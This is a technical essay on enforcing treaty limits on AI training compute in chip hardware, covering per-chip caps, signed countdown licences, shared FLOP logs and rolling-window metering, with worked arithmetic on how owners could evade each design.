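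A per-chip threshold also doesn't limit how many chips a buyer combines. Seven H20s together have slightly more TPP than one H100. Ansari notes that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can stop restricted buyers from pooling weaker chips, though the controls provide no means of doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access to chips as a shift towards managing how buyers accumulate and use computing power over time, which a cap on each chip cannot do.

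### Why no cap can enforce a total

Suppose two chips have identical readings at noon for speed, power draw and number of connections. One was unboxed this morning, and the other has just used up a lifetime budget of *T* FLOP. To enforce the budget, a rule must let the first chip run and stop the second.

A cap cannot do this because its verdict is *v* = *f*(*x*, *c*), and the readings *x* and the constants *c* are the same for both chips. Allowing both would let the second chip exceed its budget, and refusing both would stop the new chip from working at all. Adding sensors that measure only the present would not help.

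In fact, a cap that allows any work at all will eventually allow any total. Say that it permits some state in which the chip runs at a speed *r* greater than zero. The owner can keep the chip in that state, the verdict will stay the same, and the total will pass *T* after *T*/*r* seconds. The only cap that keeps the total below *T* for ever is one that refuses all work.

A budget can be written to look like a cap. The line `allow if total_flop <= 1e21` compares one reading with one constant, as Clause A does, but the meter must have been adding up FLOP since the start. Before calling a rule stateless, a designer should check that none of its readings depends on the past.

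Under Clause A, a full group of 1,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in all. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in Clause C, after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The governor still reads 1,000 on day 117, as it did on the first day, so it allows the work even though the run is now over that limit. After a year the group has done about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without ever breaking Clause A.

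Al Ramiah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. They would use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that directly track or limit total use over time.

### When a short agreement can do without a counter

The proof assumes that the owner has unlimited time. If the agreement lasts for a known period, a limit on the rate also limits the total to the maximum rate multiplied by the time. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a group can do at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day agreement containing only Clause A would therefore keep a single group below 10²⁵ FLOP without counting anything.

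For longer agreements, the group has to be smaller:

| Length of agreement | Largest group that cannot exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,858 chips |
| 90 days | 1,286 chips |
| 1 year | 317 chips |
| 5 years | 63 chips |
| 10 years | 31 chips |

These figures assume that no chip exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that groups cannot work together, so the agreement would also need a limit on chip speed and a tight cap on outside bandwidth.

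The cap also restricts owners who would never come near the total. Under a one-year agreement with a limit of 317 chips, nobody could connect 1,000 chips for a week, even though that would use only 6% of the 10²⁵ FLOP total. A cumulative budget would allow it, but the states would have to inspect extra equipment. They have to decide whether the added freedom is worth that work, and for an agreement of a few months it may well not be.

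Renewal is more dangerous because the owner can save the partly trained model at the end of 90 days and resume the run when the next term begins. By the end of the second term, a group of 1,000 chips could have put nearly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into the same model, and the governors would have no record of the first term's work.

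## Writing a cumulative budget for one chip and for many

A budget for a single chip needs only one stored number, the amount of work the chip has done so far. Suppose the limit is 10²¹ FLOP, which is Clause C's 10²⁵ divided equally among 10,000 chips:

`allow if total_flop + next_job <= 1e21`

Before each job, the governor adds the job's size to the total and compares the result with the limit. If the job fits, the governor stores the new total and lets the job run. In the notation for stateful rules, `total_flop` is the record *s* and the addition is the update function *g*.

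If the size of a job is unknown in advance, the governor can check the total at regular intervals, and the chip may overshoot the budget by up to one interval's work. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, checking every second limits the overshoot to a millionth of the budget, and checking every hour to 0.36%.

### A licence that counts down

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, works out a budget of this kind in detail. He wanted a design that a firmware update could add to chips already sold, so he kept it as simple as he could. The chip works only while it has a licence with some allowance left, and it can check a licence without a network connection.

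The licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and an ID of its own. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 6.8 days on a chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second.

When the chip starts up, it looks in its local memory for a licence that passes four checks:

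1. The chip ID in the licence matches the chip's own, so an owner can't run thousands of chips on one licence.
2. The licence ID is larger than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
4. The signature is valid.

If the chip finds no such licence, it sends an error message and does no work until it receives one. If it finds one, it stores the licence ID, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the power goes off, the chip loses any remaining allowance unless it has secure storage for it.

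The same procedure in a policy language might look like this:

```
accept licence if licence.chip == this_chip
              and licence.id > last_id
              and 0 < licence.cycles <= max_cycles
              and valid_signature(licence)

on accept:      last_id = licence.id
                remaining = remaining + licence.cycles

each cycle:     remaining = remaining - 1

allow if remaining > 0
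```

O'Gara and colleagues paraphrase the second check as rejecting any licence ID lower than the one most recently used. Taken literally, that means `>=` where Petrie has `>`, and a chip built that way would accept the same licence repeatedly. The order of the two updates also matters. If the chip credited the allowance before it recorded the ID, and the meter's value survived a power cut, the owner could cut the power between the two steps, keep the allowance and use the licence again.

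The third check protects against the regulator's own mistakes, since the signature only keeps out forgeries. Computers commonly store −1 with the same binary digits as the largest number that fits. A carelessly designed circuit with a 64-bit meter would therefore treat an allowance of −1 cycle as enough for more than 300 years.

One way to avoid such accidents is to replace the single meter with two totals that can only increase, cycles licensed and cycles used, and to allow work while the total used is below the total licensed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a suitable component, called a monotonic counter. The chip could then also report its lifetime use to the other state, which it could not do from a meter that has counted down to zero.

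Petrie points out that owners could stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator stops issuing them. Stockpiling is a serious problem if the purpose is to pause AI development at short notice, but it does not undermine a fixed total, because a saved licence still counts towards the total that the states approved. Under the invented agreement, both states would sign each licence, and a chip's budget would be the sum of the allowances in its licences.

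Some commercial chips already work in a similar way. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain processor features. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that on-chip metering still had no functional prototypes. Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread security blocks throughout the chip.

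### What to count

Clause C limits FLOP, but Petrie's meter counts clock cycles. He gives four reasons. Cycles are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, which is a simple basis for regulation. His licences only need to switch chips on or off, so they don't need a finer measure. Every AI chip can count cycles. A chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

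A designer can simplify the meter by turning a FLOP budget into a cycle budget, assuming that the chip always runs at peak speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1.7 billion cycles per second, the chip does at most about 590,000 FLOP per cycle, so 10²¹ FLOP becomes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip with that allowance cannot exceed 10²¹ FLOP, but it may do far less. If it spends half its cycles waiting for data, as may well happen in a large training run, the allowance runs out after 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the owner loses half the budget.

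The conversion also has to use the chip's fastest number format. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a constant based on 16-bit work would allow twice the intended total. Each new chip model needs its own constant.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND considered a much longer list of units, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce with the kind of work that each would track. The weaknesses in the last column concern their use for a treaty budget:

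| Unit | Work it tracks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Use of the hardware in general | Charges the owner for idle time |
| Energy | Use of the hardware in general | A more efficient chip does more work per joule |
| Uses of floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Misses work done in whole numbers |
| Uses of integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication | Misses floating-point work |
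| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and training data | Careful programming can reduce it |
| Data sent between chips | Training or inference across several chips | Misses work that stays on one chip |
| Data sent over the link to the server | Saved models, training data, training across several chips | Small compared with the arithmetic |

Even "operations" is ambiguous. Kulp and colleagues also mention multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. By the usual convention, each counts as two FLOP, so a budget of 10²¹ multiply-accumulates equals 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A policy language should require a unit next to each number and reject comparisons between quantities in different units.

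*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, argues that a licence budget must be in a unit that hardware can meter, since a chip can attest only to what it has measured. It lists FLOP, running time, tokens and calls to software tools. Tokens and tool calls are doubtful units for a treaty. A chip's arithmetic circuits handle only numbers, so software would have to recognise them, and both states would have to trust that software.

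FLOP is the natural unit for Clause C, but the counters in existing chips are not good enough because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, users can reset them. A secure meter would allow a reset only in specified circumstances, such as when a new licence arrives. The governor could also check the FLOP count against the chip's cycles and energy use. Petrie adds that the owner must lose something if there is a discrepancy, such as the rest of the current allowance. Otherwise the owner could keep trying to falsify the count without penalty.

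### How large a number the counter must hold

Many processors handle numbers of 64 binary digits, or bits, so a programmer might use a 64-bit counter by default. It can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would fill it in about 5.1 hours, after which it would typically roll over to zero. The total could never reach the budget of 10²¹ FLOP, so the governor would never stop the work.

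Clause C's limit of 10²⁵ needs 84 bits. A 96-bit counter reaches about 7.9 × 10²⁸, which one chip would take 2.5 million years to fill. This leaves room for faster chips and for adding up the work of many chips. It takes only four more bytes of storage than a 64-bit counter, so there is little reason to use a smaller one. For counting cycles, 64 bits are enough, since the counter would last 344 years at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

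The counter could instead count in units of a billion FLOP, and 64 bits would then reach 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But the governor must carry over any remainder from one job to the next. If it rounded each job down to the nearest billion, an owner could submit endless jobs of 999,999,999 FLOP without using any of the budget.

Writing a limit as `1e21` can cause a similar problem. In many programming languages, this is a floating-point number, which keeps only about 16 significant digits. Near 10²¹, the most common floating-point format can represent only multiples of 131,072. If the total is that large and the governor adds a job of 50,000 FLOP, the result rounds back to the old total. A policy language for budgets therefore needs exact whole numbers of a stated size, and the program that translates the policy should reject any limit too large for its counter.

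### Equal shares and shared ledgers

If each of ten thousand chips has a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, together they can do no more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the budget equally therefore seems to turn Clause C into a rule for single chips. The governors don't have to communicate, and each needs only the counter just described.

This works as long as the run uses exactly those 10,000 chips. An owner with 20,000 chips, each with the same share, could put 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one model. Chips also fail during long runs, and a failed chip's unused share is lost. If 500 chips fail halfway through, the run loses 2.5% of its budget unless the states issue new allowances to the replacements. The counter also includes everything a chip does, so a chip that spent last month answering customers' questions has less left for training.

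A shared ledger solves some of these problems. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest centralised licence servers, among other things, to stop owners from splitting runs to evade limits on single chips. Such a server could begin with 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and give each chip 10¹⁸ at a time, enough to keep it busy for about 17 minutes. With 10,000 chips, the server would receive about ten requests a second. Because the server deducts each allowance before the chip uses it, the total cannot exceed the limit. If every chip failed just after it collected an allowance, the run would lose 10²² FLOP, or 0.1% of its budget.

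The drawback is that the chips now depend on a connection. If the server fails, the whole run stops within 17 minutes. Both states also have to trust the server, and whoever operates it could stop the other side's work by unplugging it.

The ledger also depends on knowing which chips are working on the same run. If the owner supplies that information, they could register 10,000 chips as ten separate projects and receive ten budgets. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, while using all of it for one training run. A cloud provider might catch this by watching the connections between servers. But a developer could still pass off successive stages of one long run as unrelated runs, and the connections would look the same either way.

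### Counting all the work behind a result

Petrie and Aarne's answer is to follow the data instead of asking the owner. Each governor keeps a log of all the computation that could have influenced the data on its chip. Besides its place on the data path, the governor needs an up-to-date count of its own chip's FLOP. The method has four steps:

1. The operator turns each chip off, for long enough to erase everything in its memory, and turns it back on.
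2. The governor creates a new session ID and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the governor puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving governor reads the log, adds any sessions that are not yet in its own, and updates its count for a session if the one it receives is higher.

Without the first step, a chip could start again from zero with a partly trained model still in its memory.

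The log needs a separate entry for every session, because a single running total would count some work twice. Petrie and Aarne's example has two chips, here called A and B:

| Event | With a single total | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| A sends its result to B, which does 1,000 FLOP | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, or 3,000 |

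The correct answer is 3,000 FLOP, but the single total gives 5,000 because A counts its own 2,000 again when they come back from B. In a training run, chips exchange results thousands of times, so this error would soon make the total meaningless.

If *L*(*i*) is the count for session *i*, merging two logs means taking the larger count for each session:

*L*(*i*) = max(*L*own(*i*), *L*received(*i*))

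The total is the sum of *L*(*i*) over all sessions. The count for a session never goes down, so the larger of two counts is always the more recent. A message that arrives late or twice therefore cannot make the total wrong. Distributed databases use the same method, called a "grow-only counter".

Clause C then becomes a single line:

`allow if sum(flop_log) <= 1e25`

The policy language gains only one expression, but the governor needs all the code that creates, sends and merges the logs.

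No governor has the complete total at any moment. Chip A's log contains only the work that had been reported to A by its latest message, and the other chips have done more since. This lag hardly matters in ordinary training. If 10,000 chips combine their results about every six seconds, as in the Llama example, the log is behind by about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or six millionths of the limit.

### The size of the log and what it misses

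Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 bytes (96 bits) for the count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million sources would take roughly 30 MB, which they consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. For the 10,000 chips in the Clause C example, the log would take 280 kB.

Recording every operation instead would take far more space. They estimate that such a record would grow by 10 kB per second for each chip. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 GB per second, and every governor would need a copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues quote an earlier version of the FlexHEG idea, in which each intermediate result comes with a "receipt" for the computation behind it. Somebody would later trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up. The number of receipts would grow with every message, whereas the log grows only when a new session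 joins.

The log could still be slow to send over some links. At 125 kB/s, the outside bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a pod, a 30 MB log would take about four minutes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips in the middle of the network could combine the entries for whole groups. The states would have to agree on the groups beforehand, or a chip might appear both on its own and as part of a group.

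A long message might also include results of work missing from its log, because the governor sends the log first and the chip could keep working before the message ends. Petrie and Aarne would have the governor add an estimate of that extra work to the log, cut the message off if the chip exceeds the estimate, and hold back incoming data until the message is complete. If the estimate is 10¹² FLOP, about a millisecond's work, the error for 10,000 chips is at most 10¹⁶ FLOP, or a billionth of the limit. The error does not build up over time, because the logs keep the highest count for each session instead of adding up successive estimates.

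The log can also miss some work. Suppose a hundred chips each try to produce a worked solution to a maths problem, and the owner trains a model on the only successful attempt. The other 99 chips send nothing, so their work never enters the log, although the owner needed all hundred attempts to get one good solution. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap, which matters more now that developers use a great deal of computing power to generate training data this way.

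The log can also overcount, because it includes everything that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. Suppose two unrelated runs have each used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a chip in one sends a file to a chip in the other. The receiving run's log then totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its governors halt the work. One misdirected message could end months of lawful training, so owners would have to keep their runs strictly apart.

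### Splitting a run and calling it new

The easiest way around Clause C is to stop just below the limit, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save the model's weights to an ordinary disk, restart the chips and load the weights again. Petrie and Aarne propose that the governor attach a signed certificate, containing the full log, to any data that leaves the system. The count would continue if the owner loaded the certificate with the weights, but a dishonest owner would throw the certificate away and present the weights as new training data.

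The governor therefore has to treat any data without a history as suspect. Petrie and Aarne propose that it log the size of such data and its hash, a short code that identifies it. An auditor could then inspect the data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and sign a statement that people produced it. Sampling works well against crude attempts to hide weights. If the owner hides 810 GB of weights, the size of the Llama model, in 100 terabytes of training data, 1,000 random samples have a 99.97% chance of including some of them. Sampling works less well if the owner spreads the weights thinly, for instance through tiny colour changes in millions of photographs.

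The other option is for the governor to accept outside data only after its hash has been in a trustworthy record, such as an auditor's files or a public blockchain, for a set time. The owner can't calculate the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the waiting period can't begin until the previous run ends.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system halts each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay before a restart is three months. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs are enough, and they need only nine restarts, so the delays add up to 27 months. Running time adds to this. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, needs 11.6 days per run, or nearly four months for all ten, which brings the total to about 31 months. A much larger cluster could finish in little more than 27 months.

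The correction makes little difference to their argument that a delay of months would slow a cheat down substantially. But the delay wouldn't reduce the total amount of computation, because the chips can work on other models while one waits. With runs of 11.6 days and gaps of three months, the cluster could keep nine models in rotation and never be idle.

An owner could also split a run into parts that operate at the same time and exchange results as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne think a delay of even a few seconds might be enough, and the governor could impose it by holding the data in a buffer. A delay that short may not be enough. In the small experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups of chips exchanged corrections only every 500 steps. At the Llama run's 6.2 seconds per step, that is once every 52 minutes, so a ten-second delay would slow the run by about 0.3%. The method may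 not work as well at full size, but the states could hardly rely on that.

A delay of months would be more effective, but it would make ordinary inference impossible, because no customer will wait three months for an answer. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data immediately and keep a running total. Choosing how much to allow is difficult. A pod that reads 40,000 tokens a second receives about 7 GB of text a day, so in 110 days it takes in as much data as the whole Llama model contains. Text written by an earlier model also takes up much less space than that model's weights. A billion tokens occupy only about 2 GB and could pass on some of what the earlier model had learned.

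### Where one run ends

None of these methods settles what counts as one run. The FlexHEG log comes closest, because it tracks how much computation could have influenced a model. The states could write into the agreement that the limit covers all such computation, going back to the random numbers with which the model's training began.

Under this definition, a model's total can only go up. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then spends 10²³ FLOP a month updating it. After 20 months the model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP limit, and the company can never train it again. If the company then uses the model to write training data for a successor, the successor's log starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company can't train it at all. Companies routinely use old models to build new ones, so the definition would eventually stop most development. Negotiators should know this before they sign,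 though some may want that result.

Alternatively, the count could restart at some recognised event. The AI Diffusion Rule did something like this for models that a company derived from an open-weight model. According to Perkins Coie, the rule controlled such a model only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The count started from the open model, so several rounds of extra training would have been added together. On that wording, a company could presumably have restarted the count by publishing its weights after each round, although few companies would give away a valuable model for that reason.

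The states could also decide each case themselves, with a new run beginning only when both have signed a statement saying so. This needs no definition of a new run, but it lets either state veto the other's projects, and the engineers who prepare the statement would have to disclose something about the model.

If the states can't agree on any of this and rely on the three-month delay alone, Clause C no longer limits the total compute that goes into a model. With 10,000 chips, the owner can add 10²⁵ FLOP to a model in 11.6 days, wait three months and start again, adding about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for as long as the agreement lasts. The clause would still read "at most 10²⁵ FLOP per training run", but in effect it would limit how much work can go into one model within a given period.

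## Writing a rolling-window limit

Clause B allows each chip at most 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in any 30 days. Let *U*(*t*) be all the work the chip has done up to time *t*, *W* the length of the window and *B* the limit. The rule is then

*U*(*t*) − *U*(*t* − *W*) ≤ *B*, for every time *t*

There are infinitely many such windows, but the governor only has to check the one that ends now. If it does this before every job, it has already checked all the earlier ones.

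The first term, *U*(*t*), is the running total that a cumulative budget needs. The second is that total as it stood exactly 30 days ago, so the governor needs a different old total at every moment. A single counter isn't enough, as Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002) explain in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*. Old work continually leaves the window, and a counter doesn't record how much to subtract.

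Five methods are in common use, and only one comes close to the exact rule. The others save memory by letting the chip do more work than the clause allows, refusing work that it permits, or both. At its full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip uses up *B* in 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days and about an hour.

### A calendar month

The simplest method is to start counting again on the first of each month:

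`allow if flop_this_month + next_job <= 1.3e21`

A limit that resets each calendar month requires storing only a 12-byte counter and the current month. Network engineers call this a "jumping window" because each period begins where the last one stopped.

The word "any" in Clause B is meant to close this loophole. A chip that runs at full speed through the second half of April and the first half of May reaches nearly twice the limit in 30 days, just as it would without Clause B.

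The method can also refuse lawful work. Suppose the chip uses its whole allowance in the first half of May. The work it did on 1 May becomes more than 30 days old over the course of 31 May, so Clause B would allow the chip to do that much again during the 31st. The method refuses this work because the counter doesn't reset until midnight.

The states could prevent the double allowance by using fixed 30-day periods and halving the limit for each. No 30-day window touches more than two such periods, so the total in any window could never exceed *B*. (Halving might not be enough with calendar months, since a window that starts on 31 January usually touches three of them.) But the halved limit would give an owner who runs the chip steadily only half of what Clause B allows.

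### A full log

The governor could instead record the time and size of every job and add up the sizes from the last 30 days. But the owner decides how large the jobs are, and could fill the governor's memory by submitting many small ones. At a thousand jobs per second and 20 bytes per record, 1.3 million seconds of work would produce 26 GB of records, and even smaller jobs would produce more.

It is safer to make one entry per second, however many jobs the chip runs. Thirty days of 12-byte entries take 31 MB. The total can be wrong by at most one second's work, which is less than a millionth of *B*.

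If the chip only ever runs at full speed or not at all, one bit per second is enough, and the log shrinks to 324 kB. An exact log cannot be much smaller. Datar and colleagues note that an exact count of the busy moments among the last *N* takes memory proportional to *N*. This is because, if the chip stayed idle for the next 30 days, the count would drop by one whenever a busy second left the window and stay the same whenever an idle second did. Anyone watching the count could therefore reconstruct the whole history, so the governor must have stored it.

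### A ring of smaller counters

A compromise is to keep one total per day. The governor has 31 counters, for today and the previous 30 days, and at midnight it clears the oldest and starts using it for the new day:

```
each job:     day_use[today] = day_use[today] + job

at midnight:  today = (today + 1) mod 31
              day_use[today] = 0

allow if sum(day_use) + next_job <= 1.3e21
```

The 31 counters take 12 bytes each, or 372 bytes in total. Their sum covers at least 30 days and, just before midnight, almost 31. It therefore includes all the work done inside the window, but it may also include up to a day's work from before the window began. At full speed, a day's work is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 6.6% of *B*. So the chip can never exceed the limit, but the governor may stop it when it has done only 93.4% of what the clause allows.

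A programmer might well use 30 counters instead, since the clause mentions 30 days. The sum would then cover between 29 and 30 days. The governor would never block lawful work, but the chip could exceed the limit by 6.6%. The phrase "in any 30 days" doesn't specify how many counters to use.

Smaller slices reduce the error. If the governor divides the window into *k* slices, it needs *k* + 1 counters, and the error is at most what the chip can do in *W*/*k*:

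| Slice | Counters | Memory | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 31 | 372 bytes | 6.6% of *B* |
| One hour | 721 | 8.7 kB | 0.3% of *B* |
| One minute | 43,201 | 518 kB | 0.005% of *B* |

These errors assume a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For a chip twice as fast with the same limit, they double.

If the chip is off for four days, it misses four midnight steps, so the governor must clear four counters when the power comes back. It must work out that number from the date. If it cleared one counter at every start-up instead, the owner could erase the whole record by restarting the chip 31 times. The date must come from a clock that the owner can't set forward.

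### A token bucket

A token bucket does without a history altogether. It holds up to *b* tokens, each good for one FLOP, and refills at a steady rate *r* until it is full. A job may run only if there are enough tokens for it. The governor can work out the refill whenever a job arrives, so it has nothing to do in between:

```
each job:  tokens = min(b, tokens + r * (now - last_time))
           last_time = now
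           allow if next_job <= tokens
           on allow: tokens = tokens - next_job
```

It needs only the number of tokens and the time of the last update, about 20 bytes in all.

At the start of any window the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and during the window it gains at most *rW* more. The chip can therefore do no more than *b* + *rW* in any period of length *W*. To enforce Clause B, the designer has to choose *b* and *r* so that

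*b* + *rW* = *B*

The obvious choice, a bucket as large as the limit that refills at the average rate the limit implies (*r* = *B*/*W*), does not enforce the limit. The bucket size plus one window's refill is then 2*B*. At full speed the chip would take 30.2 days to empty a full bucket, so it could again run for a whole window without stopping.

If *b* and *r* do add up correctly, the chip never breaks Clause B, but the owner has to give something up. A large bucket allows long bursts but refills slowly, and a small one does the opposite:

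| Bucket size *b* | Refill over 30 days, *rW* | Longest run at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of *B* | 90% of *B* | 2.7 days |
| 50% of *B* | 50% of *B* | 10.0 days |
| 90% of *B* | 10% of *B* | 14.3 days |

Once the bucket is empty, the chip can work only as fast as tokens arrive. If *b* is half of *B*, the chip then runs at a quarter of full speed, and an owner who always has work waiting gets only half the lawful amount in the long run. A small bucket would suit a chip used to answer customers' questions at a steady rate, but any of these buckets would restrict a developer who trains for two weeks and then spends two weeks studying the results.

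### An exponentially weighted average

The last method also keeps only one number and a time. The governor maintains an average speed *A* in which recent work counts most and older work gradually fades. After a time Δ*t* at speed *u*, the new average is

*A*(new) = *A* · *e*^(−Δ*t*/τ) + *u* · (1 − *e*^(−Δ*t*/τ))

where the time constant τ sets how quickly the past fades. Work done τ ago has about 37% of the weight of work done now, and no work ever disappears completely.

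For Clause B, a designer might set τ to 30 days and cap *A* at *B*/*W*, which is 5.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Starting from an average of zero, the chip could run at full speed for 20.9 days before reaching the cap, then continue at about half speed. In 30 days it would perform 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 69% more than the limit *B*.

The same settings also block lawful work. Suppose the owner runs the chip for 15 days, leaves it idle for 15 and then starts again, which Clause B allows. The average still includes part of the first run when the second begins, so the governor stops the second run after 12.7 days.

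In general, if *L* is the cap on the average, this method allows up to *L*(*W* + τ) in any window. Setting *L* to *B*/(*W* + τ) prevents a breach, but when τ equals *W* it also halves the long-run allowance, as the middle token bucket does.

An exponential average also requires more awkward arithmetic than a token bucket. In *Flow Enforcement Algorithms for ATM Networks*, Dittmann, Jacobsen and Moth (1991) compared circuits that limit how much traffic each customer of a data network may send. They found that updating an exponential average only when traffic arrives requires circuits for logarithms and exponentials. A token bucket needs only a multiplication. Two governors that round exponentials differently could also produce different decisions for the same chip.

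### Intel's power limit

Mass-produced chips have used exponential averaging for years, though for a different purpose. Intel's processors can briefly draw more power than their cooling system can handle indefinitely, as long as the average stays within a limit. Rotem's (2011) slides on Intel's Sandy Bridge processors show an exponential average over 30 to 60 seconds. According to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, the processor itself keeps a count of the energy it has consumed and uses that count to control its power limits.

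The datasheet for a recent processor family (Intel, 2026) defines several limits. PL1 limits average power, and PL2 is a higher threshold above which the processor quickly tries to limit a spike. Tau is the averaging constant for PL1. These settings need very few bits. In another family, the PL1 limit takes 15 bits and its time window takes seven (Intel, 2025). Seven bits allow only 128 windows, each 14% to 25% longer than the one before, and each processor sets its own maximum.

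The datasheet, Intel (2026), specifies an exponential average. The register page calls the seven-digit setting a "time window", which a reader could easily take for the *W* in a rolling-window limit, and a note in another Intel document refers to a "moving average of energy usage", which would fit either method. The difference is large. Suppose a processor starts from idle and then draws 1.25 times PL1. Its average would reach the limit after 0.8 Tau over a true window of length Tau, but only after 1.6 Tau with an exponential average. The datasheet accordingly warns that a processor may sustain PL2 for longer than Tau.

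This does no harm in a computer, since a heat sink also warms up and cools down roughly exponentially. A treaty limit has no such physical counterpart. Intel's design also relies on the start-up firmware, which typically locks the register so that later software can't change the limits. Under Clause B, the other state has no reason to trust the owner's firmware.

The periods also differ, as thirty days is more than 40,000 times as long as a minute. If a power cut erased the average in an Intel processor, the estimate of the processor's heat would be wrong for a short time, whereas losing the record for Clause B would give the owner another 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

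Intel's precedent shows that a chip can meter itself and act on an average with little hardware. It is not evidence that such a limit would withstand an owner who wants to break it, or that a chip could apply one over a month.

### How little memory an approximate count needs

Computer scientists have worked out how much memory an approximate rolling count requires. Datar and colleagues invented a method, the exponential histogram, that groups busy moments into buckets (which have nothing to do with token buckets). For Clause B, each moment can be one second, and the method works as follows:

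1. Each new busy second gets a bucket of its own.
2. When there are too many buckets of one size, the governor merges the two oldest into one of twice the size.
3. Each bucket stores its size and the time of its latest busy second, and the governor deletes the bucket when that second leaves the window.

The record is therefore detailed for recent work and coarse for older work. Only the oldest bucket can be partly outside the window, so the method counts half of it, and the error is at most half that bucket's size. A governor would do better to count the whole bucket, because it would then never underestimate the chip's use, although the maximum error would double. *Approximate Maintenance of Maximum Subarray Sum in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) still presents the method as a fundamental technique.

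To keep the error within a fraction ε of the true count over *N* moments, the histogram needs memory on the order of

(1/ε) · log² *N* bits

Datar and colleagues also prove that no other method, even a randomized one, can do fundamentally better. The histogram's memory grows in proportion to its accuracy but hardly at all with the length of the window. Doubling Clause B's window to 60 days would double the size of an exact log but increase the histogram's by only about a tenth.

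For Clause B, *N* is 2,592,000 seconds. At the hourly ring's error of 0.28%, the histogram formula gives about 2,700 buckets of 27 bits each, or 9.1 kB. The ring is far simpler and takes slightly less memory, 8.7 kB. If the histogram counted FLOP instead of busy seconds, so that it could handle a chip running at half speed, it would need about 43 kB.

The ring can compete with an optimal method because its accuracy guarantee is weaker. The histogram's error is a fraction of the true count, so the count stays accurate even if the chip has hardly worked all month, whereas the ring's error is a fixed amount of work. Datar and colleagues reject slices of equal length because most of the activity could fall into the one slice that is partly outside the window. This matters little for Clause B because the amount of work a chip can do in an hour is limited. An error of one hour's work would be large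 for a chip that has worked for two hours, but that chip is far below the limit, so the governor will let it continue.

*Succinct Approximate Rank Queries* (2017) gives the corresponding bound for a fixed error. If each of *n* readings is at most ℓ, and the total may be wrong by Δ, the memory required is on the order of

ℓ*n*/Δ + log *n* bits

With an error of one hour's work, this comes to about 740 bits, or 93 bytes. A chip could get close to that by storing one bit per hour, set to 1 whenever the running total passes another hour's worth of full-speed work, and carrying over the remainder. The error would grow to about two hours' work. This would save more than 8 kB compared with the ring, but inspectors would also have to check the code that handles the remainder, whereas the ring is just a list of totals and a loop that adds them up. The ring is probably the better choice unless protected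 memory is very scarce.

### Why the treaty has to name the method

Clause B has one meaning as mathematics, but each of these methods turns it into a different limit:

| Method for Clause B | Memory | Most work possible in 30 days | Lawful work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar month | One counter and the month | 2.59 × 10²¹ FLOP, 99% over | Up to a day's work in a 31-day month |
| Log with one entry per second | 31 MB | *B* | Up to one second's work |
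| 30 daily counters | 360 bytes | 1.39 × 10²¹ FLOP, 6.6% over | None |
| 31 daily counters | 372 bytes | *B* | Up to 6.6% of *B* |
| 721 hourly counters | 8.7 kB | *B* | Up to 0.3% of *B* |
| Token bucket, *b* = *B*/2 | About 20 bytes | *B* | Up to half of *B* in the long run |
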